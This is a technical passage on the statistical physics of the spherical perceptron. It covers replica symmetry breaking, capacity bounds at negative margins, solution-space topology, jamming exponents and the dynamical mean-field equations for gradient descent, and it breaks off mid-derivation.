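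To find x(q), Franz and colleagues start from the smallest groups. If a constraint has gap h at the centre of such a group, it holds for a fraction $\Phi(h/\sqrt{1-q_M})$ of the points scattered around that centre. The logarithm of this fraction is the starting value of a function f(q, h), and Parisi's equation extends it to larger and larger groups:

$$f(q_M,h)=\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\sqrt{1-q_M}}\right),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial q}=-\frac12\left[\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial h^2}+x(q)\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right)^2\right].$$

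A second equation runs the other way, from the largest groups to the smallest, and gives the distribution P(q, h) of the gaps at each level. In practice, one guesses x(q), solves both equations, uses the results to improve the guess, and repeats until x(q) stops changing.

Wherever x(q) rises smoothly, the solution must also satisfy

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(q)^2}=\alpha\int dh\,P(q,h)\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial h^2}\right)^2,\qquad \lambda(q)=1-q_M+\int_q^{q_M}x(p)\,dp.$$

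Franz and Parisi explain that a solution with separate steps is stable if the left side is larger than the right. With full symmetry breaking, the two sides are equal over the whole range of overlaps, so the solution is exactly at the edge of instability.

### Where the symmetry breaks

The same inequality tells us when the replica-symmetric guess first fails. With a single overlap q, the guess is stable as long as

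$$\alpha\int\frac{dh}{\sqrt{2\pi q}}\,e^{-(h+\kappa)^2/2q}\left[\frac{d^2}{dh^2}\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right)\right]^2<\frac{1}{(1-q)^2}.$$

The values of α and κ at which the two sides are equal form the de Almeida–Thouless line, named after the two physicists who discovered this kind of instability in a model of disordered magnets.

We can check the guess at the capacity it predicts without solving anything numerically. As q approaches 1, the second derivative tends to −1/(1−q) for negative h and to zero for positive h. The factors of (1−q)² cancel, and the condition becomes

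$$\alpha\,\Phi(\kappa)<1.$$

At κ = 1 the predicted capacity is 0.52 and αΦ(κ) is about 0.44, below the limit of 1, so the guess is stable. At κ = 0 the product is 2 × ½ = 1, which is at the limit. At κ = −0.5 the predicted capacity is 4.77 and the product is 1.47, so the guess is unstable. The same is true at every negative margin, so the symmetry must break at some density below the predicted capacity.

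Franz and colleagues find that the line has two branches. One lies in the UNSAT phase and runs exactly along κ = 0 for all α above 2. Crossing it to negative margins always leads to full symmetry breaking. The other branch lies in the SAT phase at negative margins, and is the one a perceptron crosses as it receives more patterns.

At low density, every negative margin has a connected phase in which the replica-symmetric ansatz holds. According to Franz and Parisi, one can move continuously between any two solutions in this phase. The phase that follows as density increases depends on the margin.

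| Margin | Changes as the constraint density rises |
|---|---|
| Zero or positive | None before the capacity |
| Moderately negative | Gradual change to full symmetry breaking, then capacity |
| In a range around the changeover | Gradual change to one-step breaking, then full breaking, then capacity |
| Strongly negative | Abrupt split into exponentially many groups, then a few groups dominate, then full breaking, then capacity |

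Franz and colleagues resolved the changeover near κ ≈ −2.05 into two thresholds, which is why the table has an intermediate row.

The test for the type of transition relies on x(q) being a cumulative probability, which cannot exceed 1 or decrease as q increases. At the de Almeida–Thouless line, the equations give the value m of x at which the single overlap begins to spread out. If m is above 1, an abrupt transition must already have happened at a lower density. If m is below 1, the transition can be gradual, and its type depends on the slope of the new curve. A rising curve means full breaking. If the equations give a falling curve, x(q) cannot follow it, and the breaking is one-step.

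The abrupt sequence requires a very large number of patterns. At κ = −2.05, each obstacle covers only 2% of the sphere, and the capacity is roughly 140 patterns per weight. The gradual sequence is the relevant one for a perceptron with a margin of −0.5 or −1.

### The abrupt sequence

At strongly negative margins, the first transition is the dynamical one, where almost all of the volume of solutions splits into about exp(NΣ) groups. Here Σ is the complexity. As soon as the groups form, solutions in the same group overlap much more than solutions in different groups. The total entropy still changes smoothly because it is the sum of Σ and the entropy inside a typical group, so calculating the total volume alone would not reveal the transition.

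In Urbani's account, once the solutions have split into groups, a search that moves in small steps from a typical solution explores that solution's group and never reaches the others. This assumes that N goes to infinity before the running time does. In a finite system, the search eventually escapes.

As the density rises further, Σ falls. When it reaches zero, a few groups hold almost all of the volume, which was previously spread over exponentially many. Physicists who study glasses call this point the Kauzmann transition, and computer scientists call it condensation. At still higher density, the groups split into hierarchies of smaller groups, which is the counterpart of the Gardner transition in spheres.

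Graph colouring is the task of colouring the nodes of a random network so that no two linked nodes match. Its set of solutions breaks up in a similar sequence, but Urbani notes that the relevant groups of colourings still have a finite entropy when they disappear, whereas a group of perceptron solutions shrinks towards a single point. Continuous weights make this shrinking possible, and the power laws at jamming depend on it.

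### The capacity at negative margins

Because the replica-symmetric guess overestimates the capacity, its formula still gives an upper bound:

$$\alpha_c(\kappa)\le\frac{1}{(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa)+\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)}.$$

At κ = −0.5, Φ is 0.3085 and φ is 0.3521. The denominator is 1.25 × 0.3085 − 0.5 × 0.3521 = 0.2096, so the bound is about 4.77. A perceptron with 1,000 weights can satisfy at most about 4,770 random constraints at this margin, more than twice as many as at zero margin.

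Stojnic (2023), in *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity*, reports that the mathematician Michel Talagrand conjectured the bound and that a later proof confirmed it. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the replica method. Stojnic then computed lower values with random duality theory, which compares the original problem with simpler random ones at successive levels of refinement.

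| Margin κ | Replica-symmetric bound | Stojnic's lowest value | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.770 | 4.698 | 1.5% |
| −1 | 13.27 | 12.29 | 7% |
| −1.5 | 43.77 | 36.40 | 17% |
| −2 | 173.4 | 124.8 | 28% |

The last level of refinement changed these values by about half a percent or less, so further levels should change them little. Winer and Herderschee's replica calculation agrees with Stojnic's results at the corresponding levels. At κ = −3, they find a capacity of about 2,526, just over half the replica-symmetric bound of 4,916. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi have since computed the exact capacity with full symmetry breaking.

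For small negative margins, the simple formula is good enough for most purposes, even though it rests on a wrong picture of the solutions. One-step breaking alone improves it only when κ falls below about −0.61. Winer and Herderschee write that their simplest approximation differs from the next one by less than 0.01%, but this holds in their numbers only at κ = −3. At κ = −1 the two differ by almost 4%.

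### The probability that a solution exists

For finite N, the probability P that a solution exists falls gradually from near 1 to near 0 around the capacity. Winer and Herderschee work out this fall from the fact that, as n goes to zero, Vⁿ tends to 1 if V is positive and stays at 0 if V is zero. The average of Vⁿ over patterns therefore tends to P.

Parisi's usual matrices always give P = 1, so they are no use beyond capacity. Winer and Herderschee instead let the overlap depend on the number of copies, as q = 1 − γn, which makes the copies merge as n goes to zero. In the simplest version, the result is

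$$\frac1N\log P=\min_{\gamma>0}\left\{\frac12\log\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}+\alpha\log\int\frac{dg}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-g^2/2}\,e^{-\min(g-\kappa,\,0)^2/2\gamma}\right\}.$$

At low density the minimum lies at infinite γ and equals zero, so P is not exponentially small. Beyond capacity the minimum is negative. For very large α it approaches α log Φ(−κ), the value for a single fixed weight vector satisfying every constraint by chance.

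With symmetry breaking included, log P falls in proportion to N(α − α_c)² just above capacity. Adding k patterns beyond capacity raises α by k/N, so log P falls in proportion to k²/N, and P drops noticeably only when k is of order √N. With 10,000 weights at κ = −0.5, the capacity is about 47,000 patterns and the transition is spread over on the order of a hundred, so the capacity line is sharp for networks of realistic size.

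In the rare solvable cases beyond capacity, Winer and Herderschee expect just one patch of solutions. They also suggest using P to test data for structure. If a perceptron fits a data set so large that P would be tiny for random patterns, the data are probably far from random.

### Groups, rare regions and traps

The replica calculation behind the phase diagram describes typical solutions, those drawn uniformly from the whole volume. A change in their overlaps does not prove that the set of solutions has split into separate pieces, as Kent-Dobias states explicitly. If two large lobes were joined by a thin corridor, almost every pair of random solutions would lie either in the same lobe or in opposite lobes, so the overlap would take two values, just as it would without the corridor. Strictly speaking, Franz and Parisi's calculation shows only that nearly all the volume beyond the transition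 lies in separate groups, although they describe the space there as disconnected.

Rare solutions do not show up in the entropy or x(q). Suppose a region contains a fraction exp(−0.01N) of all solutions. For N = 10,000 that is less than 10⁻⁴³, far too little to affect either quantity. The region could still be connected and easy to reach, and it could even link typical solutions to one another, as the centre of a star-shaped set does. Training does not draw solutions uniformly, so it may well end up in such a region.

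The loss also has local minima above zero, where gradient descent can get trapped. These are not solutions, so they contribute nothing to the Gardner volume, and their number has no fixed relation to the number of groups of solutions. For example, the function (x² − 1)² has two separate zeros and no other minimum. Its solution set is disconnected, but gradient descent reaches a solution from every starting point except x = 0.

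Franz and Parisi found such traps in the perceptron when they simulated it at α = 3. The violations disappeared only at κ ≈ −0.43, but Winer and Herderschee's calculated capacities imply that solutions already exist at κ ≈ −0.25, so between these two margins the minimiser was stuck at positive loss while solutions existed elsewhere. The perceptrons had only 50 to 400 weights, and the stopping point varied slightly with the search procedure, but these effects are much too small to explain the gap. The gradient-descent threshold therefore cannot be determined from the equilibrium phase diagram.

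### Holes and separate pieces

Whether the solutions form separate pieces is a question of topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. Kent-Dobias (2024), in *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, studied this question using the Euler characteristic. For a closed surface, this number is 2 minus twice the number of handles, so it is 2 for the surface of a ball and 0 for the surface of a doughnut. For several separate surfaces, it is the sum of their individual values. A large positive value therefore suggests many separate pieces, and a large negative value suggests many handles. The same intuition applies in higher dimensions.

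The calculation is for random equations on a sphere, each requiring a polynomial to equal a target value. In an example with cubic polynomials and half as many equations as variables, the average Euler characteristic is negative and exponentially large in magnitude for low targets. It turns positive at a target of about 1.394, which suggests that the set of solutions has shattered. Beyond about 1.440, there are no solutions.

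With linear equations, by contrast, the result is consistent with a single sphere until the solutions vanish, as we should expect, because a plane cuts a sphere in a smaller sphere. The perceptron's constraints are also linear, but they are inequalities, and the fragmentation at negative margins has to come from that difference.

Inequalities also create edges and corners in the solution set, which rule out the Euler-characteristic method. The 2025 work by Kent-Dobias studies these corners. A corner is a solution where N − 1 constraint boundaries meet, just enough to fix a point on the sphere. An inscribed sphere touches N boundaries, which fix its radius as well as its position.

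A triangle shows how the two are related. Start with a tiny circle in each corner and let it grow while it keeps touching both sides. The centres of the three circles trace three lines, which meet at the centre of the inscribed circle. In a more complicated region the lines form a branching network that ends at the corners and branches at the centres of the inscribed spheres. If a piece in D dimensions has no holes, the network is a tree, and n inscribed spheres come with exactly

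$$n(D-1)+2$$

corners. For the triangle, n = 1 and D = 2, which gives three. A hole closes a loop in the network and uses up corners. In one of Kent-Dobias's drawings, a region without holes has 15 corners and 13 inscribed circles. After two corners meet and enclose a hole, there are 13 of each.

In the perceptron both numbers grow exponentially with N, so Kent-Dobias compared their logarithms, again with the replica method. For negative κ, the behaviour changes at the density

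$$\alpha=1+\frac{|\kappa|\,\Phi(|\kappa|)}{\varphi(\kappa)}.$$

This density is about 1.98 for κ = −0.5, 4.48 for κ = −1 and 37 for κ = −2, less than half the capacity in each case. Below this density, inscribed spheres vastly outnumber corners, so the solution set has many holes. Kent-Dobias pictures the set as mostly connected, like a sheet with holes punched in it. Above this density, the two counts agree to leading order, which probably means the set consists mainly of pieces without holes.

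The number of pieces is still unknown. At this level of precision, the ratio of corners to inscribed spheres is the same whether there is one large piece or a great many small ones. Distinguishing the two cases would require the next correction in N, which Kent-Dobias did not compute.

Corners can also form groups without separating. At low densities, where the solution set is mostly connected, they still group where many boundaries happen to cross. At high densities they go through the same sequence of phases as typical solutions, but each transition comes at a higher α. Kent-Dobias's explanation is that many uniformly drawn solutions satisfy the constraints with room to spare, so they also solve the harder problem with a larger margin, whose solutions break up at a lower α. Corners belong to only one margin. Other researchers sampled the boundary by minimising a convex function over it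 and found the transition at a lower density than for typical solutions. The density at which solutions appear to break up therefore depends on how one samples them, and nobody has yet calculated the density at which the set itself first breaks up.

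## Jamming: the state of the system when the last solution disappears

Just before a group of solutions disappears, it has shrunk almost to a point, with constraints on every side. This is the jamming transition, and it happens at the capacity for the whole set of solutions but can happen earlier for a particular algorithm. The jammed weights have nearly the same structure in both cases, although the theory covers only jamming at the capacity.

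Contacts are the constraints that hold the weights in place. In the UNSAT phase, these are the violated constraints. Lowering the margin κ towards jamming shrinks all the violations to zero, so at the transition the contacts have a gap of exactly zero, like spheres that touch without overlapping. The contact number c is the number of contacts divided by N.

At a minimum the forces of the contacts, $f_\mu=|h_\mu|$, balance apart from a component along x that the spherical constraint absorbs:

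$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{\mu\in\text{contacts}} f_\mu\,\xi^\mu=\nu x .$$

All contact forces vanish at jamming, but their ratios stay finite. Forces at jamming are therefore given relative to the average force.

### Counting contacts

When N = 3, the particle moves on the surface of an ordinary sphere. For κ < 0, it must avoid round obstacles, which grow until it has no room left. Trapping it takes three obstacles closing in around it, because it can slip out sideways between two that touch. For κ > 0, the particle must instead stay inside the overlap of spherical caps. Two contacts are then enough to trap it, because the overlap of two shrinking caps contracts to the point halfway between their centres, and every step from there leaves at least one cap.

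The sign of κ makes the same difference for any N. If jammed weights x have fewer than N contacts, some direction u is perpendicular to all the contact patterns. Force balance makes x a combination of these patterns, so u is also perpendicular to x. Rotating x towards u by an angle t multiplies ξ·x by cos t for every contact, so each gap changes from zero to κ(cos t − 1). If κ < 0, this is positive, so all the contacts open and the weights were not jammed. If κ > 0, it is negative, so the rotation violates the constraint at every contact.

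A negative margin therefore requires at least N contacts. More than N would take a coincidence, because each contact is an equation and there are only N unknowns: the N − 1 coordinates of x on the sphere and the margin at which jamming occurs. So c = 1, which physicists call isostatic. Franz and colleagues obtain the same value from the replica equations along the whole jamming line at negative margins.

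For κ ≥ 0, the contact number at capacity is

$$c=\alpha_c(\kappa)\,\Phi(\kappa).$$

The number of contacts per weight at jamming is 1 for κ = 0, about 0.44 for κ = 1 and about 0.20 for κ = 2. A perceptron with 1,000 weights and margin κ = 1 jams at about 520 patterns, of which about 437 are contacts, known in machine learning as support vectors.

Φ(κ) is also the fraction of constraints that random weights violate. Franz and Parisi's full distribution of gaps explains why. At capacity, the positive gaps follow the same Gaussian curve as before training, even just above zero, while all the probability that was below zero has moved to exactly zero. For negative margins, however, many constraints have gaps very close to zero.

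### The curvature of a minimum

The Hessian also shows why the contact number matters. It is the sum of $\xi\xi^{T}/N$ over the contacts, plus ν times the identity matrix. A pattern has length close to √N, so $\xi\xi^{T}/N$ is nearly a projector onto the direction of ξ. Each contact therefore stiffens the minimum in one direction.

Franz, Parisi and colleagues (2015) argue in *Universal Spectrum of Normal Modes in Low-Temperature Glasses* that these directions can be treated as independent for large N. Minimisation adapts x to the patterns, but each gap sums so many components that the resulting correlations do not affect the spectrum to leading order.

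To find the eigenvalues λ, let $G=(z-\mathcal H)^{-1}$ and let g(z) be the average of 1/(z − λ). The product of G and z − $\mathcal H$ is the identity, and its trace gives

$$(z-\nu)\,g-\frac1N\sum_{\mu\in\text{contacts}}\frac{(\xi^{\mu})^{T}G\,\xi^\mu}{N}=1 .$$

If G did not depend on a given pattern, the corresponding term in the sum would equal g, because the pattern points in a random direction. Including the pattern's own projector changes g to g/(1 − g), so

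$$z-\nu=\frac1g+\frac{c}{1-g}.$$

This is a quadratic equation for g. Its solutions are complex when z lies inside the spectrum, and the imaginary part gives the density of eigenvalues:

$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda-\lambda_-)(\lambda_+-\lambda)}}{2\pi(\lambda-\nu)},\qquad \lambda_\pm=(\sqrt c\pm1)^2+\nu .$$

For c < 1, a further fraction 1 − c of the eigenvalues equal ν exactly, because no contact acts in those directions. The full spectrum is the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory, shifted by ν. *Vibrational density of states of jammed packing* (2020) uses a Hessian of the same form for soft spheres in many dimensions.

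A minimum cannot have negative eigenvalues, which leaves the four cases that Folena and colleagues distinguish. The table describes the soft modes in each case, which are the directions of very low curvature, by the frequency ω = √λ at which a unit mass would oscillate. D(ω) is the density of these frequencies.

| Minimum | Condition | Soft modes |
|---|---|---|
| Hypostatic | c < 1, ν ≥ 0 | None if ν > 0; at jamming ν = 0, and a fraction 1 − c of directions is flat |
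| Isostatic | c = 1, ν = 0 | D(ω) constant down to ω = 0 |
| Stable hyperstatic | c > 1, (√c − 1)² > −ν | None below a positive frequency |
| Marginal hyperstatic | c > 1, (√c − 1)² = −ν | D(ω) proportional to ω² |

Hypostatic minima occur only at positive margins, because a negative margin makes ν negative above jamming. At κ = 1, the minimum is hypostatic from capacity up to α ≈ 1.19, where c reaches 1. At higher α, it is hyperstatic and stable. At negative margins, the theory predicts isostatic minima at jamming and marginal hyperstatic minima above it.

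A hypostatic jammed state can't move freely along its flat directions, because the rotation argument shows that doing so creates new violations. The Hessian doesn't reflect these because it is computed only from existing violations.

Compression requires extra contacts. Let p be the sum of all violations divided by N, the perceptron's version of pressure. Close to jamming, −ν is about |κ|p, and the stability condition becomes

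$$(c-1)^2\ge 4|\kappa|\,p .$$

A marginal minimum has just enough contacts to be stable. In the UNSAT phase, at a distance ε from jamming, the pressure is proportional to ε and the loss to ε², but the excess of contacts, c − 1, grows like √ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the excess only by a factor of 10.

Marginal minima near jamming are soft for two reasons. Below a frequency $\omega_*=\sqrt{-\nu}$, the hierarchy of minima makes D(ω) grow like ω². Above it, D(ω) is nearly constant, as at an isostatic point. At jamming, $\omega_*$ falls to zero and only the constant part remains. Real glasses also have more low-frequency vibrations than crystals. Not every solvable glass model follows the ω² law. *From non-universal spectra at the RS-RSB transition to the universal $\omega^4$ regime* (2026) describes one with an ω⁴ law in its glassy phase.

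Franz, Parisi and colleagues checked the spectrum by minimising the loss from random weights, with N = 1,600 and α = 4. At κ = 0.5 and κ = 0, the eigenvalues followed the predicted curve with no adjustment. At κ = −0.3 the algorithm stopped in local minima, but the Marchenko–Pastur law still fitted, with c = 1.42, ν = −0.037 and a lower edge at zero. At negative margins, the lower edge approached zero as N grew. So local minima found by an algorithm are marginal too, even though the theory that predicts this describes only the lowest minima.

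### Small gaps and weak forces

At negative margins, two power laws describe the jammed state. For small gaps and small forces,

$$P(h)\propto h^{-\gamma},\quad \gamma=0.41269\ldots,\qquad P(f)\propto f^{\theta},\quad \theta=0.42311\ldots$$

Very small gaps are therefore unusually common and very weak forces unusually rare. Halving a small threshold h reduces the number of gaps below it by a factor of 1.5, compared with 2 for a regular distribution. Halving a small force threshold reduces the number of forces below it by a factor of about 2.7.

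Franz and colleagues derive these numbers from the equations of full replica symmetry breaking. As jamming approaches, solutions in the same smallest group become almost identical, and 1 − $q_M$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^{b}$ with b = 1.41574. In this limit, the equations for small h no longer depend on α or κ and match those for hard spheres in infinitely many dimensions. These equations determine b, and the other two exponents follow from γ = (2 − b)/b and θ = (3b − 4)/(2 − b).

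A stability argument links γ and θ without replicas. Matthieu Wyart devised it for spheres, and Franz and Parisi adapted it to the perceptron. For κ < 0, finding the largest possible margin at fixed length is equivalent to finding the longest vector x that satisfies the constraints at fixed κ. At an isostatic solution, N contacts determine x. Now open the weakest contact, with force F, by a small gap s while keeping the other N − 1 closed. The weights can move in exactly one way, and their squared length changes by

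$$\Delta|x|^2=-Fs+ANs^2,$$

where A is a positive constant of order one. The vector first gets shorter, but beyond s* = F/(AN) it is longer than before. The original x can then be a stable maximum only if another constraint blocks the motion before s reaches s*.

The weakest of N forces is of order $N^{-1/(1+\theta)}$, so s* is of order $N^{-(2+\theta)/(1+\theta)}$. The smallest gap, which decides when a new contact forms, is of order $N^{-1/(1-\gamma)}$. It must not exceed s*, and comparing the exponents gives

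$$\gamma\ge\frac{1}{2+\theta}.$$

The calculated values satisfy this with equality, since 1/2.42311 = 0.41269. For N = 1,000, ignoring constants, s* and the smallest gap are both about 8 × 10⁻⁶. If the gap distribution were regular, the smallest gap would be about 10⁻³, more than a hundred times too large to stop the motion.

For κ > 0, the equivalent task is to find the shortest vector. Opening a contact makes x longer at every s, so the jammed state is stable even without small gaps. This is consistent with the regular distributions on the convex side.

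### The test on states out of equilibrium

The exponents come from an equilibrium calculation. To see whether they also describe the output of an algorithm, Franz and Parisi measured the gaps and forces in the jammed states from their simulations, which had 50 to 400 weights. They did not try to equilibrate these states.

Both distributions were compatible with the theory, and the force data were better. In a plot for α = 4, the small forces follow a line with its slope set by the predicted θ and only its height fitted. The plot tests the predicted exponent but does not measure it independently. Franz and colleagues later extended the comparison to 1,600 weights.

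Isostaticity makes such tests more precise. The forces vanish at jamming and are hard to measure there. But with N contacts, force balance has only one solution up to an overall scale, so one can calculate the force ratios from the contact patterns alone.

The Franz–Parisi paper gives the constraint density of these simulations as α = 3 in the text but α = 4 in the caption of the force plot. Only α = 4 fits the final margin of about −0.43. At that density, Franz, Parisi and colleagues found jamming at a margin of −0.409 with 1,600 weights, and Sclocchi and Urbani (2020), in *Proliferation of non-linear excitations in the piecewise-linear perceptron*, found it at about −0.42. At α = 3 there would be fewer patterns per weight, which would allow a margin closer to zero.

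The correction weakens the evidence for traps. Under the replica-symmetric formula, solutions at α = 4 can exist only up to a margin of −0.405, so minimisation fails over a narrow range of margins at most, whereas α = 3 implied a wide one.

### What produces the power laws

The non-convex perceptron at jamming is isostatic, marginally stable and split into a hierarchy of groups. Variants of the model that lack one of these properties help identify the cause of the power laws.

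Random linear programming keeps isostaticity but removes the hierarchy. Franz and Parisi let x be any vector of N real numbers, add a random constant to each constraint, and look for the largest κ that all the constraints allow. The problem is convex, and for α > 2 it has a finite maximum. There are N + 1 unknowns, counting κ, so N + 1 constraints meet at the maximum and c tends to 1. The replica solution is also marginally stable, but the gaps and forces have regular distributions, which simulations confirmed. Isostaticity and marginality together are not enough to produce singular distributions. The stability argument does not apply because maximising κ is no longer equivalent to maximising the length of x.

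With a different loss, the power laws can occur away from jamming. Under the squared loss, they disappear as soon as the perceptron enters the UNSAT phase. *Critical jammed phase of the linear perceptron* (Franz, Sclocchi and Urbani, 2019) replaces the squared loss with the ordinary hinge loss, which equals |h| for a constraint with negative gap h. The force then jumps from 0 to 1 as a gap becomes negative, and a constraint can stay at exactly zero gap with any force in between. A minimum can therefore have such contacts even at positive loss. Away from the contacts the hinge loss is linear, so only the shift ν contributes curvature. When ν is negative, the minimum needs N contacts to hold it in place.

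They minimised this loss for 1,024 weights at α = 5. At a margin of about 0.22 and a loss of about 1.0 per weight, far from jamming, they found c = 1 and gap exponents of about 0.41 on both sides of zero. Forces became rarer near both 0 and 1, with exponents of about 0.42. At a margin of about 0.76, where the loss has a single minimum, c was below 1 and the distributions were regular. The margin is positive in both cases, so above capacity the criticality depends on whether the loss has many minima. *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024) notes that spheres with a linear repulsion show the same criticality far from jamming.

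These minima break down under small disturbances. Franz, Sclocchi and Urbani (2020), in *Surfing on minima of isostatic landscapes*, slowly raised the pressure and let the margin adjust. A minimum lasts until one contact force leaves the range from 0 to 1. The system then loses that contact, and the weights slide until new contacts form, which can dislodge further contacts. Each resulting avalanche ends in another isostatic minimum, and avalanche sizes follow a power law with the same statistics as in hard-sphere packings under strain. In the convex phase, the minimum moved continuously.

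Sclocchi and Urbani added a second kink to the loss by doubling its slope for violations larger than 0.3. Constraints collected at both kinks. The number at each kink varied between samples, but the total was N throughout the non-convex phase. The gaps followed a power law on each side of both kinks, again with an exponent close to 0.41. They attribute the criticality to the combination of a kinked loss and a non-convex problem.

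Non-convexity alone does not guarantee that a system has the usual number of contacts for its degrees of freedom at jamming. Ellipsoids can rotate, which adds degrees of freedom, but their disordered packings jam with fewer contacts than the usual count requires. Donev, Connelly and colleagues explain this through second-order conditions in *Hypoconstrained Jammed Packings of Nonspherical Hard Particles*. Motions that the contacts permit at first order still lead to overlaps at second order. The rotation argument for κ > 0 works in the same way.

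*Universality of jamming of non-spherical particles* (2018) maps ellipsoids to spheres with variable diameters and finds hypostatic jamming without power laws in the gaps or forces. *Mean field theory of jamming of nonspherical particles* (2019) builds the corresponding perceptron by adding variables that act as orientations.

| System | Contacts | Non-convex | Power laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron at jamming, κ < 0 | Isostatic | Yes | Yes |
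| Perceptron at jamming, κ > 0 | Hypostatic | No | No |
| Squared loss above jamming, κ < 0 | Hyperstatic | Yes | No |
| Random linear programming | Isostatic | No | No |
| Linear loss above jamming, many minima | Isostatic | Yes | Yes |
| Ellipsoid-like models at jamming | Hypostatic | Yes | No |

In these examples, power laws occur only where the state is isostatic and the problem is non-convex. In the stability argument, isostaticity ensures that losing one contact frees exactly one motion, and non-convexity makes that motion favourable once it has gone far enough. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Franz and Parisi wrote that the link with replica symmetry breaking still lacked an interpretation.

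### Why equilibrium exponents describe trapped states

There is no reason to expect minimisation from random weights to find the typical solutions or lowest minima that the replica calculation describes. Folena and colleagues nevertheless report that simulations of gradient descent in the perceptron and in sphere packings reproduce the equilibrium exponents within numerical precision. They list explaining this agreement as an open problem.

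Several of the perceptron simulations used BFGS, which estimates curvature to choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The agreement therefore does not seem to depend on following the steepest path.

The stability argument partly explains the agreement, because it applies to any jammed isostatic state, regardless of how an algorithm reached it. But it gives only an inequality between γ and θ. To get an equality, one must also explain why the algorithm stops at the edge of stability, and even then one exponent remains undetermined.

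Franz and colleagues call it an important conjecture that local algorithms can reach only marginal minima when every variable interacts with many others. In the p-spin model, however, Folena and colleagues report that gradient descent reaches a marginal minimum from a random start but a stable one from a configuration equilibrated at a low enough temperature.

Franz and colleagues suggest another reason for the close agreement in the perceptron. With full replica symmetry breaking, the relevant local minima have the same loss per weight as the lowest minimum, to leading order in N. This could explain why their spectra look similar, but it does not prove that descent must end in minima with the equilibrium exponents.

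The paths that descent takes may also matter. In soft-sphere packings, Bautista and Corwin found that the force points mainly along directions of positive curvature, so the path follows the border between basins from one saddle to the next. These saddles help determine the final minimum, but an equilibrium calculation does not include them. Sclocchi and Urbani therefore call deriving the exponents from the dynamics an open problem. Such a derivation would have to follow the weights from their random start to the minimum.

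## The equations that describe gradient descent in large perceptrons

During training, the N weights of a perceptron follow N coupled equations, because every violated pattern exerts a force on every weight and every weight affects every gap. In the limit of infinitely many weights, dynamical mean-field theory replaces them with a single stochastic equation for the history of one typical gap. Agoritsas and colleagues derived it for the perceptron both with path integrals and with the dynamical cavity method. The cavity method is easier to follow because it needs only a first-order expansion and the central limit theorem.

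The starting point is gradient flow, written here with the force f(h) = max(−h, 0) that a pattern exerts:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=-\nu(t)\,x_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{M}\xi_i^\mu f(h_\mu).$$

At time zero the weights are independent of the patterns, and the gaps are Gaussian. Gradient descent then moves the weights in response to the violated patterns, so the products ξ·x are no longer sums of independent numbers, and we can't average over the patterns as if x were fixed. The cavity method avoids this problem by adding a new variable to a system that has already run without it.

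### Adding one weight

Suppose we have recorded a complete training run with N weights. We repeat the run with one extra weight x₀, which gives every pattern an extra random component $\xi_0^\mu$. For the old weights, the only difference is that each gap shifts by

$$P_\mu(t)=\frac{\xi_0^\mu\,x_0(t)}{\sqrt N}.$$

With 10,000 weights this shift is about 0.01, so we only need to keep effects proportional to it.

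The new weight obeys the same equation as the others. The force on it depends on the gaps, which now differ from the recorded ones for two reasons: the direct shift $P_\mu$, and the response of the old weights to that shift. For large N, the total force on x₀ becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_\mu\xi_0^\mu f(h_\mu)\;\to\;\eta(t)-c(t)\,x_0(t)+\int_0^tM_R(t,t')\,x_0(t')\,dt'.$$

The term η(t) comes from the recorded gaps. These do not depend on the new components $\xi_0^\mu$, so the sum over patterns has independent random signs and is Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Its covariance is

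$$M_C(t,t')=\alpha\,\langle f(h(t))\,f(h(t'))\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over gaps. Physicists call η a noise, although gradient flow has no randomness of its own. The noise is the combined pull of all the patterns, which looks random because the patterns are random. It varies smoothly in time, since a constraint with a large violation now probably had a large violation a moment ago.

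The second term is the direct effect of the shift. If x₀ reduces a pattern's violation, that pattern immediately pulls less in the direction x₀ has taken. The sum of this effect over all violated patterns acts like a spring that pulls x₀ towards zero. Its stiffness c(t) is the number of violated patterns per weight at time t.

The integral describes the delayed effect of x₀, which acts through the old weights. Suppose x₀ reduced the violation of some pattern at an earlier time t′. The pattern then pulled less on the old weights, so they moved less towards satisfying it. If x₀ now moves back, the violation is larger than it would have been without x₀, and the pattern pulls x₀ towards its earlier value. The kernel $M_R$ measures the strength of this memory. A shift in one gap also changes all the other gaps slightly, but these changes enter the sum with random signs and cancel to leading order.

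The last step is to notice that x₀ is special only because we added it last. Its equation must therefore hold for a typical weight x:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\tilde\nu(t)\,x(t)+\int_0^tM_R(t,t')\,x(t')\,dt'+\eta(t),\qquad\tilde\nu(t)=\nu(t)+c(t).$$

The starting value x(0) is a standard Gaussian number.

### Adding one pattern

The kernels are averages over gaps, so we also need an equation for a gap. This time we add a new pattern ξ with gap h to a recorded run. It exerts an extra force $\xi_if(h)/\sqrt N$ on each weight. The effect on any single weight disappears as N grows, but the changes in the N weights all point along ξ, so together they still affect the new pattern's gap in that limit.

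To see this, multiply the equation for each weight by $\xi_i/\sqrt N$ and add up the results. The extra force contributes f(h) times $|\xi|^2/N$, which is 1 for large N. The noises on the different weights add up to a new Gaussian noise with the same covariance. The sum of the products $\xi_ix_i/\sqrt N$ is h + κ, so the result is

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=f(h(t))-\tilde\nu(t)\,[h(t)+\kappa]+\int_0^tM_R(t,t')\,[h(t')+\kappa]\,dt'+\eta(t).$$

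The initial value h(0) is Gaussian with mean −κ and variance 1. The equation for h is the same as the equation for a typical weight, with h + κ in place of x, except for the force f(h) from the pattern itself.

### Closing the equations

The memory kernel still needs a formula. Let ψ(t,t′) be the response of a gap at time t to a brief disturbance at t′ that makes the constraint appear more violated than it is. The disturbance increases the pattern's pull, so the gap rises, but only if the constraint is violated at t′. Afterwards, ψ follows the linearised gap equation:

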